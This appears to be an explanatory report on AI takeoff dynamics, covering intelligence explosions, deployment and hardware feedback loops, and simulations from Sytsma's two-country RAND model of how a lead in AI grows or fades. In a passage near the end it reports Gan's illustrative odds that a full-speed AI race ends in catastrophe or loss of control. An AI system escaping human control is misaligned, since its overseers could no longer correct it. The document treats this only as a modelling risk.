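# Intelligence explosion, deployment feedback and hardware advantage: timelines and policy levers

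## Leads, feedback loops and four ways to time a takeoff

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments increasingly treat the competition as one between countries. In most past technologies, the leader's advantage faded because rivals copied the technology, hired people who understood it or bought it. AI might differ, since a lead could help its owner get further ahead. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen. Those who expect it also disagree about the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply. Their estimates range from a few months to twenty years.

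Technological leads have often faded, but not always. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) recounts how England passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out anyway. Copying takes time even with good espionage, and the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project, still needed four more years to build a bomb. In AI the lags have often been shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" model within months. But a comparison published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, shows a lead that grew. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's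 in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Britain's income lead over Mali widened even though Britain lost its monopoly on machines to other industrial countries, so whether a lead fades depends on which lead is measured and over whom.

### Three ways for a lead to grow

The oldest argument for a growing lead comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to stay under human control. His argument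 shows that a loop exists but not how much each round adds. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop could slow down instead of exploding.

Deployment feedback starts when many people use a company's AI. The company sees where the AI fails, collects data on real tasks and learns how to fit it into ordinary work. If that experience improves the product, more people use it, and the company learns more. A rival with an equally good model but few users would fall behind. This can happen even if the AI can't do research.

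In the remaining mechanism, hardware advantage, AI earns income that pays for chips, data centres and power, and the extra computing power supports better AI and more of it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip might bring in $20 an hour or more, and its owner would want to buy as many as the factories could make. Publishing the leader's algorithms would not by itself stop this loop, because a follower would still lack the chips.

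*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, combines all three mechanisms in one model of a leader and a follower.

### Rates, levels and logarithms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer needs computing power, or compute, to train it, to run experiments that test research ideas, and to run it for users. All three uses need the same chips, so a company that gives more chips to customers earns more now but has fewer left for research. The loops can therefore interfere with each other.

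Progress also comes from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computation. 80,000 Hours estimates that efficiency gains have increased the number of AI models a fixed stock of chips can run by more than threefold a year over the past five years. Researchers often multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount of computation that would have given the same result with the old algorithms. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with roughly half of the growth coming from more computing power and half from better software.

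A feedback loop is a process whose output raises its own later growth. Understanding its effect on a lead requires separating levels from growth rates. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, starts with the ordinary case, in which two economies grow at the same percentage rate. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, it stays eight times the size, although the absolute gap widens every year.

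Now suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output, as it might if output could buy more AI workers. A leader that starts at twice the follower's size will be three times as large by the time the follower has grown by a third, and six times as large by the time the follower has grown by two thirds. The gap widens even though both countries follow the same growth rule, because the leader is further along. The example assumes that they neither trade nor copy each other. Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to the whole argument, since a country behind the frontier can adopt what the leader had to discover.

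Economists usually record a gap of this kind as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Parity is then 0, a gap of 0.5 means the leader is about 65 percent ahead, a gap of 2 means a lead of about sevenfold, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. On this scale, a constant difference in growth rates adds the same amount to the gap every year, while a fading lead has a half-life, the time in which half of the gap disappears. In Sytsma's example, the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.14 a year, so its half-life is about five years. A fourfold lead would shrink to twofold after five years and to about 1.4-fold after ten. A self-widening gap has a doubling time instead. Its growth is easy to underestimate because each doubling of the logarithmic gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

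### What a six-month lead is worth

People in the field tend to state leads in time, as in "the Chinese laboratories are six months behind". The strategic value of a six-month lead depends on how much progress happens in those months. If the inputs to AI capability multiply by *g* every year and the follower is *T* years behind on the same path, the leader always has *g*^*T* times the follower's inputs. In an economy that grows 2 percent a year, a half-year lead is an advantage of about 1 percent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, the same lead gives the leader √10, or about 3.2, times as much.

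Davidson and Houlden think automated research would more likely than not compress three years of progress into one at some point. Three years of progress at the old pace is a factor of a thousand, so a six-month lead would then amount to a factor of about 32, even though the follower would still be only six months behind.

A 32-fold advantage in effective compute is an advantage in inputs, and nobody can reliably say how much income or military strength it would bring. Davidson and Houlden quote a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. The advantage is also temporary if nothing else changes. The follower's burst ends six months after the leader's, and then both are back on the slower path and the gap is 3.2 times again. Whether the lead lasts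 depends on what the leader does in the meantime. It might buy up chips, sign customers or begin another round of research that the follower cannot match.

Kokotajlo makes a similar calculation using history. The essay assumes that an AI transition will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and it argues that a power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. It later equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 industrial years, which implies a speed of 30 to 300 times. At the speed first assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches thirty years.

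### Four clocks

Someone who asks how soon an AI takeoff will come may have any of four things in mind.

One way to time a takeoff is by the threshold at which a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining. For AI research, Davidson and Houlden place it where doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Below that threshold, fully automating research causes a jump in the speed of progress, which then slows again. Above it, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. Crossing the threshold doesn't always have a large effect. In Sytsma's simulations, when the gap between leader and follower was self-reinforcing but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

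Once a feedback loop is running, its speed depends heavily on physical delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. New chip designs take many months to become working chips, and new chip factories take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives similar figures for a company that wants more compute: almost no wait to rent chips, about half a year to buy them, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build a leading-edge factory. "Fast" and "slow" forecasters disagree partly because they expect different loops to dominate. According to 80,000 Hours, those who expect an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months mostly have algorithms in mind, and those who expect 5 to 20 years mostly have chips and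 robots in mind. Some forecasts instead estimate the time between two levels of AI capability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that in 2023 Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

Outsiders may learn of all this late. A laboratory can use its best systems for its own research before it sells them, and Kokotajlo expects leading companies to "go quiet" at some point. The change would appear in national accounts even later, because firms have to adopt a technology before it raises output. Kokotajlo gives a precedent in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Anyone watching output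 would have noticed a century and a half after the outcome was fairly clear. Kokotajlo warns against leaning on the analogy. The essay is also about when people lose the ability to reduce the dangers of AI, rather than when one country falls behind another, though statistics would lag behind events in both cases.

The last clock measures the time until a follower can no longer recover. That time has no exact value because it depends on what the follower is able and willing to do. Sytsma tests follower responses that begin when the leader's income is five times the follower's, and finds that most come too late when AI research accelerates itself. Although a fivefold income gap would be obvious to everyone, the research lead that produced it might not have been, so the follower can lose its chance to recover before the evidence is clear.

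Some apparent contradictions between forecasts disappear once the different ways of timing a takeoff are separated. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one. In Sytsma's simulation runs that have both an intelligence explosion and a hundredfold income gap, the leader takes about ten years on average to open that gap. The first figure is about software in a laboratory, while the second is about the incomes of whole economies. Adoption, construction and copying all affect how faster software progress changes national incomes, and Sytsma counts only part of a software speed-up as a lasting national lead. Ten years is still fast, because the leader's income would have to outgrow the follower's by about 58 percent a year. Both forecasts could be right, or both wrong, and the ten years don't measure how long a follower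 has to respond.

### Strategic and economic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo argues that this requires less than people suppose, because a project does not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. If every project can use published discoveries and also keeps some of its own discoveries secret, the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead, and it can widen its lead by making them only slightly faster than its rivals.

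Sytsma's decisive economic advantage describes a trend, whereas Bostrom's term describes a position that one could in principle check for on a single day. In Sytsma's definition, feedback widens the economic gap, and the follower's feasible policies cannot restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". This could be true while the gap was still small. Which timescales are relevant is a matter of judgement, and Sytsma adds that the condition need not be permanent. It can also hold when both sides have equally good frontier models. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's blog essay with the same title as the report, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match American ones in January 2025. Its efficiency narrowed the gap in capability but did not change the gap in data centres.

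Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance turns into political or military dominance. Forethought thinks it could, without any act of aggression, if a country or trading bloc produced more than half of world output and made a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology, and if growth led to further growth.

### Who can pull which lever

A policy lever is a measure that changes the strength of a feedback loop, the size of a lead or the time left to respond. Leaders and followers have different levers. A leader can guard its research, refuse to export chips or slow down its own automated laboratories. The first two have a drawback, since, as Forethought points out, a government that blocks sales abroad lowers its own country's output to raise its share of world output. A follower can copy, recruit, subsidise data centres and close its market to the leader's products, but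 it cannot order the leader's laboratories to slow down.

In one of the responses that Sytsma tests, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its data centres. Few followers could do that, because it requires control of a bottleneck in the supply chain. The Netherlands has this kind of leverage because it is home to ASML, whose machines chip factories depend on. Even a much larger economy may have none if it has no place in the supply chain. At present, though, the United States, the leader, imposes the best-known controls of this type on China, the follower.

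## A two-country model that contains all three mechanisms

The leader and the follower in Sytsma's model can each be a country or a bloc of allies. The model tracks only the gaps between them, so it does not forecast how rich either becomes. It applies to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do, but does not predict when AGI will arrive. Its purpose is to find out which assumptions make an early lead fade or grow.

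### How AI workers produce an income gap

A country's output in the model depends on its capital (productive assets other than AI hardware), its technology and its effective labour. Effective labour is human workers plus AI workers, with each AI worker counting as η (eta) human ones. If a country has one AI worker per person, and each does the work of four people, its effective labour is 1 + 4 = 5 per person. Sytsma lets η range from 1 to 16. A value of 16 would fit an AI that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, about 4.2 times as many, and is up to four times as efficient.

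All gaps are logarithms, as before, so 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Let *x* be the gap in technology (how productive each unit of labour is), *z* the gap in deployment (how much effective labour each country gets by putting AI to work), *h* the gap in AI hardware and *k* the gap in other capital. The gap in income per head, *y*, is then

```
y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)
```

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income.

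If capital adjusts quickly, investment follows productivity at once, and both *k* and the income gap equal *x* + *z*. If it adjusts slowly, *k* closes only 7 to 12 percent of its distance from *y* each year. In the slow case, if *x* + *z* jumps to 1 while *k* is still 0, the leader is at first twice as rich as the follower, and the ratio then rises gradually towards 2.7. This delay gives the follower some time to copy the technology before the leader's investment catches up. Sytsma treats the two cases as extremes, with real economies somewhere in between.

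### The equations of motion

Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps:

```
change in x = φ + λ_x × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)
change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λ_z × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)
change in h = ψ + μ × y + λ_h × h
```

In the technology equation, λ_x (lambda) is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If it is negative, the follower is catching up by copying. If it is positive, better technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower can copy, which is how an intelligence explosion enters the model. The β (beta) term is what the leader learns from wider use. The leader learns only from AI that is running, so a shortage of hardware limits this learning too.

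Better technology also leads to wider use, with strength ρ (rho). The deployment gap closes at rate λ_z as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI. The τ (tau) term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, and it pulls deployment back towards what the chips and power supply allow.

The hardware equation contains the reinvestment loop, in which an income gap makes the leader's hardware grow faster. The strength of this effect is μ (mu), and λ_h is the rate at which a hardware gap closes as the follower builds hardware. The remaining terms, φ, ξ and ψ, are head starts in technology, deployment and hardware that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. At φ = 0.5, for example, the leader's technology pulls ahead by about 65 percent in a year.

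| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x, technology feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge at the negative end, automated AI research at the positive end |
| λ_z, deployment feedback on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption |
| λ_h, hardware feedback on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories (2.5 to 6.5 years) and data centres (1.25 to 5.5 years) |
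| μ, from income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year |
| β, from deployment to technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, from technology to deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | Judgement |
| φ, ξ, ψ, head starts | 0 to 1 a year | Judgement |

Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ are "entirely without empirical precedent". Some of the better-grounded ranges also rest on indirect evidence. How fast smartphones spread, for instance, doesn't measure how fast one country catches up with another in using them.

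### When a gap widens

Once the head starts have faded, only the feedback terms remain. If λ_x is above zero, the technology gap always widens, because it adds to its own growth and learning from deployment can only increase that growth. Without the other loops, the gap would double in about seven years with λ_x at 0.1 and in 1.4 years with λ_x at 0.5, the top of the range.

A gap can also widen when λ_x is negative, provided technology and deployment keep each other going. Suppose hardware is no obstacle. The technology gap grows only if the gain from learning, β × *z*, is larger than the loss to copying, so *z* has to be more than |λ_x| / β times *x*. The deployment gap grows only if ρ × *x* is larger than the loss from catch-up, so *z* has to be less than ρ / |λ_z| times *x*. Both gaps can grow together only if there is room between these two limits, which requires

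```
β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z
```

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

If λ_x = −0.14 (a half-life of five years) and λ_z = −0.17 (a half-life of about four years, as with smartphones), their product is 0.0238. With β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the loop has a strength of 0.02, which is below that product, so the lead fades. If ρ is 0.2, the strength is 0.04, which is above it, and the lead grows.

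For a long time, though, the two cases don't look very different, because the gap can grow slowly in the unstable case and take longer than a career to close in the stable one. Once technology and deployment have settled into their long-run proportions, the log gap takes about 15 years to double in the unstable case and about 54 years to halve in the stable one. A leader that starts 65 percent richer would be about 3.5 times as rich as the follower after twenty years in the first case and still 47 percent richer in the second.

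### When hardware is the limit

If the leader's lead in deployment would exceed its lead in hardware, *h* takes the place of *z* in both learning and income. With fast capital the income gap becomes *x* + *h*, and the yearly change in the hardware gap becomes μ × *x* + (λ_h + μ) × *h*. Both gaps can then grow together only if

```
β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)
```

In this loop, income pays for hardware, more hardware leads to wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The parameter μ appears on both sides because a hardware lead also raises income directly, and that income pays for more hardware.

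With λ_x = −0.14, λ_h = −0.2 and β = 0.3, the lead starts to widen when μ passes about 0.064. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending about 6 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. For comparison, global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of world output. Divergence would again be slow near the threshold. Even at μ = 0.1, the top of the range and equivalent to wartime spending, the logarithmic gap would take about 13 years to double. With β = 0.9, it would take less than four years, so the speed of the hardware loop depends heavily on how much companies learn from use.

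Hardware can also stop a lead from growing. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three gaps close at a rate of 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With unlimited chips the lead would widen, because β × ρ (0.08) exceeds λ_x × λ_z (0.0225). But once hardware becomes the limit, the comparison is 0.01 against 0.015, so the lead fades.

Slow capital makes the algebra longer without changing the economic logic much. Sytsma finds that it mainly delays divergence.

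### Four thousand simulated futures

Since nobody knows the right parameter values, Sytsma drew each one at random, independently and uniformly from its range, and simulated the gaps over twenty years. Four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment give eight scenarios, each run 500 times. The leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower in the following shares of runs.

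| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly affects whether the lead eventually fades, which happens in 20 to 24 percent of runs in every scenario. Because the equations are linear, a bigger initial gap grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as a small one, but it starts closer to a hundredfold. A logarithmic gap of 0.5 must double a little more than three times to reach 4.6, which is a hundredfold gap, so a run needs a doubling time of about six years or less to get there within twenty years. The deployment example above, with a doubling time of 15 years, would count as divergent but fall far short of a hundredfold gap in that time.

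The hundredfold threshold is convenient but arbitrary, and Sytsma reports that using a fiftyfold threshold changes the share by only about one percentage point. But a hundredfold gap is extreme. If the leader invested a tenth of its income in AI hardware, a follower with the same population would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the line, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Of the other 82, the hardware loop produced 80 and deployment feedback alone produced 2. Sytsma's blog essay gives a median time of about 10 years for the explosion runs, some of which took only three, and about 14.5 years for the others. The second median covers only the 82 runs that reached the line before the simulation ended at year 20. Most runs without an explosion did not reach it in that time, so the median makes accumulation look faster than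 it usually is in the model.

### Why deployment feedback rarely acts alone

Sytsma attributes the rarity of pure deployment cases to the "knife-edge nature" of the conditions they need. But the inequality itself is easy to satisfy. When β and ρ range from 0 to 1, their product exceeds λ_x × λ_z in about 86 percent of the draws without an explosion.

Hardware limits the deployment feedback loop. The average ρ is 0.5 and the average μ is about 0.05, so a technology lead widens the deployment gap roughly ten times as fast as an income lead of the same size widens the hardware gap. The deployment gap soon outgrows the hardware gap, and from then on the loop depends on chips and data centres. Sytsma also assigns each run to a mechanism when it crosses the hundredfold line, so a run counts as a hardware case if deployment feedback starts the lead and hardware investment finishes it. Sytsma suggests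 that deployment feedback may start the divergence and reinvestment then sustain it.

There is another reason not to read much into the number two. The model tracks only the gaps between the two countries, so it treats the leader as short of hardware whenever its lead in use exceeds its lead in hardware, even if both countries have idle chips. If two countries had identical data centres but one had put AI into twice as many hospitals and offices, the model would hold that country back, though in reality it could keep expanding its use of AI until its data centres were full. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how much deployment feedback matters when computing power is plentiful.

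### Five draws out of eight

The range of 39 to 62 percent depends on how Sytsma sampled λ_x, so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and values above zero produce an intelligence explosion. So 62.5 percent of the draws, or about 2,500 runs, contain one by assumption. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the remaining 1,500 or so.

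Only some of the rest of those 1,500 runs converged. About 840 runs converged across the whole simulation, and all of them must have had a negative λ_x. The other 650 or so diverged without an explosion, most of them too slowly to matter much within twenty years.

The share of runs with a hundredfold gap changes almost in proportion to the share with an explosion. In the simulations, 62.5 percent of runs have an explosion, and an average of 51 percent have a hundredfold gap. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 10 percent chance, but accepts everything else in the model, should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 percent of cases. At a 25 percent chance, the figure would be about 24 percent. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of roughly 60 percent is close to 62.5 but can't justify it, because their estimate concerns progress in laboratories, not national leads.

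The upper end of the range also has a problem. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI that fully automates AI research would plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Sytsma takes from their work a doubling of software efficiency every six months (about 1.4 logarithmic units a year) and a fourfold speed-up after automation. The extra progress is then 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 units a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for a country's technology and that a quarter of that half remains after copying, which gives about 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

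But 0.53 is how far the leader pulls ahead each year, whatever the size of its lead, whereas λ_x multiplies the lead that already exists. With λ_x at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 grows by 0.05 in a year and a gap of 4 grows by 2 (ignoring compounding within the year). The two readings agree only when the gap is about 1, a 2.7-fold lead. At larger gaps the model makes an explosion faster than the calculation behind it supports, and at smaller gaps it makes it slower. This affects the times as well as the shares, since runs with a large λ_x reach a hundredfold gap soonest.

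Sytsma defends the wide ranges on the grounds that nobody has the evidence for narrow ones, and that the results describe patterns across assumptions rather than forecasts. The report also shows that some choices hardly matter. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of divergent runs by less than a percentage point, and a much wider range of depreciation rates makes no material difference. However, none of the reported checks varies how often λ_x is positive, and the headline result depends on that choice.

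The comparison between mechanisms is more reliable. In the model, an explosion leads to a huge gap far more often than accumulation does, and usually sooner. This matters for policy because, in Sytsma's tests, follower responses that stop the hardware loop are much less effective against an explosion.

### If people remain a bottleneck

The model adds AI workers to human ones, which makes them perfect substitutes. AI can do every task a person can, so effective labour always rises in proportion to the AI added. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and concludes that imperfect substitution would affect the timing and size of divergence without necessarily preventing it. The appendix works through the algebra but reports no new simulations. Its argument that the difference between perfect and imperfect substitution fades as AI becomes widespread holds only if the elasticity of substitution,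 a measure of how easily AI can replace people, is above 1.

Suppose, for example, that AI labour per person is equal to 100 workers in the leading country and one worker in the follower.

| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's advantage in effective labour |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | About 50-fold |
| 2 | About 30-fold |
| 0.5 | Less than twofold |

At 0.5, people are the limiting input and extra AI adds almost nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes such a world, in which AI remains a tool and scarce human thinking limits its effect on output. The leader could still get ahead through technology that makes its people more productive, but more AI workers alone would not make it a hundred times richer.

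Sytsma could fairly answer that an AI isn't AGI if people are still indispensable. That is true by definition, but it means the model applies only once the last important bottleneck is gone. Economists are far from agreeing on what happens before or after that point. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews several growth models and calls their output paths "radically assumption-sensitive".

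### Fixed rates of copying

The parameters stay the same whether the leader is twice or a hundred times as rich as the follower. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy and might catch up faster. Sytsma accepts this in a footnote, which says that if catch-up strengthens as the gap widens, the gap approaches a "very large, but finite" size instead of growing forever.

There is a little evidence on this from AI companies. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. But a stronger rival did not predict a better new model after controlling for the developer's previous model. That looks more like easy gains from a low base than copying, and it concerns companies, not countries. A reader's comment on Forethought's essay argues, contrary to Sytsma's footnote, that leaks and spying happen at a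 human pace, so copying wouldn't speed up a hundredfold if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster.

A deeper difficulty is that λ_x combines self-improvement and copying in one number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the two separately for a leader and a follower. With the same computing power, the leader's research becomes ten times as fast between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month through copying alone, which gives the gap a half-life of about six and a half months. The fastest copying in Sytsma's range gives a half-life of 2.3 years.

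Gan's rate comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurement. In that scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. The gap is also between leading AI programmes, and a country could match the leader's models long before it matched the leader's productivity. Still, if technology spread that quickly, λ_x could be negative in the middle of an intelligence explosion. With λ_h at −0.2, even the highest values of β and μ in Sytsma's ranges would then not start the hardware loop.

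### Two blocs and no accidents

The model uses income per head and leaves out population. That is a strange way to decide who can buy more chips, since a small rich country has a smaller budget than a large, somewhat poorer one. Sytsma acknowledges that the model also omits third countries and alliances, but doesn't estimate how much they would change the results. In Forethought's argument, a leader needs more than half of world output because the other countries could otherwise outgrow it by trading with one another. Forethought also expects American AI companies to compete for business abroad and use their AI in, say, German factories. Much of the new technology, and perhaps much of the income, would then end up outside the leading country.

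Models with different assumptions can produce the opposite result. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and finds that China may gradually narrow the gap in output and, under some conditions, overtake the United States. That result depends on rapid growth in the number and ability of China's AI agents, much as Sytsma's depends on how often the technology gap feeds back on itself.

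Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators intend, and presents the findings as conditional on that. Gan includes the risk of a catastrophe or loss of control. In the main scenario, a leader that develops at full speed has a 75 percent chance of such an outcome within 18 months, and a milder version uses 25 percent. Gan offers both figures as illustrations, not estimates. Even at the lower figure, about one such race in four would end in disaster long before either side could become a hundred times richer. The risk would also give the leader a reason to slow its own research, which would make λ_x partly a choice.

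## Intelligence explosion: when AI research speeds itself up

Most of the huge gaps in Sytsma's simulations arise because AI research speeds itself up. The argument that it will do so has four premises: AI becomes able to do AI research, better AI enlarges the research workforce, that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and research doesn't run short of other inputs, such as computing power for experiments.

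Good's argument contained only the first two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that these two are not enough for an explosion.

Most of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and training on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this version because it doesn't have to wait for new chips. They define an explosion as years of progress happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a weaker test, "self-sustaining acceleration", which requires only that progress keeps speeding up without more staff or chips. Progress could pass this test and still take decades to become dramatic.

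### Tasks that stay with people

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI, but AI does not yet design and develop its own successor, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

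AI will probably help with some parts of the work much more than others, which would limit the overall gain. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step's computing needs to a tenth reduces the total by 45 percent. Cutting them to a thousandth still reduces the total by less than 50 percent, because the first step hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved makes up most of the total. Some improvements are also limited in themselves. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if AI can write and run experiments but can't judge which ones are worth running, research will have to wait for humans who can.

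Explosive growth doesn't require AI to automate every task at once, though, provided the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which slow human tasks hold growth back, but automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag. In a simpler version, automating just 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth, but the figure is that low because this version leaves out the main difficulty by assuming that human tasks can never become a bottleneck.

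### From better AI to more researchers

Once AI can do an expert researcher's job, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves no chips for customers. But even a small fraction of 20 million would be a very large research staff, and a software improvement that halved the computation each AI needs would double its size.

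But twenty million researchers may not get much more done than two million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by making the same goods twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. To get more from a larger workforce, someone has to divide up the problems and recombine the answers, and some problems can't be solved until others are.

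More researchers can't always make up for less capable ones either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that, in the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

The point about quality has a good answer. AI researchers can work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats models that count only cheaper labour as something like a lower bound. The answer to Trammell is weaker. A developer could use some of the efficiency gains to run each AI faster instead of running more of them, which avoids duplication, but chips limit how fast a single AI can think. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have tested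 the usual equations only against growth of a few percent a year, so the equations may fail for a workforce this large.

### Returns to research effort

If the workforce does grow, it still has to grow fast enough to offset diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and in fields from farming to computer chips, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

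Suppose that AI does all the research, the chips stay fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency. At *r* = 1.2, doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new effort as the one before. But there are twice as many researchers, so the doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

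| *r* | New effort, relative to the last doubling | Time, relative to the last doubling | End of the series if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | About 55 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | About 21 months |

The series "ends" only in the mathematical sense that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In practice, *r* must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. This uncertainty matters most when *r* is only slightly above 1, because software must then improve far more to speed up research by the same amount. For research to reach ten times its original pace, software must become about 130 times as efficient if *r* is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2.

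Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, high enough for an explosion, but the 90 percent intervals are much less conclusive. For language models the interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but for computer vision it runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and for the third area from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

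These estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly in the same years, and some algorithms help only at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for it to use. Existing estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running them.

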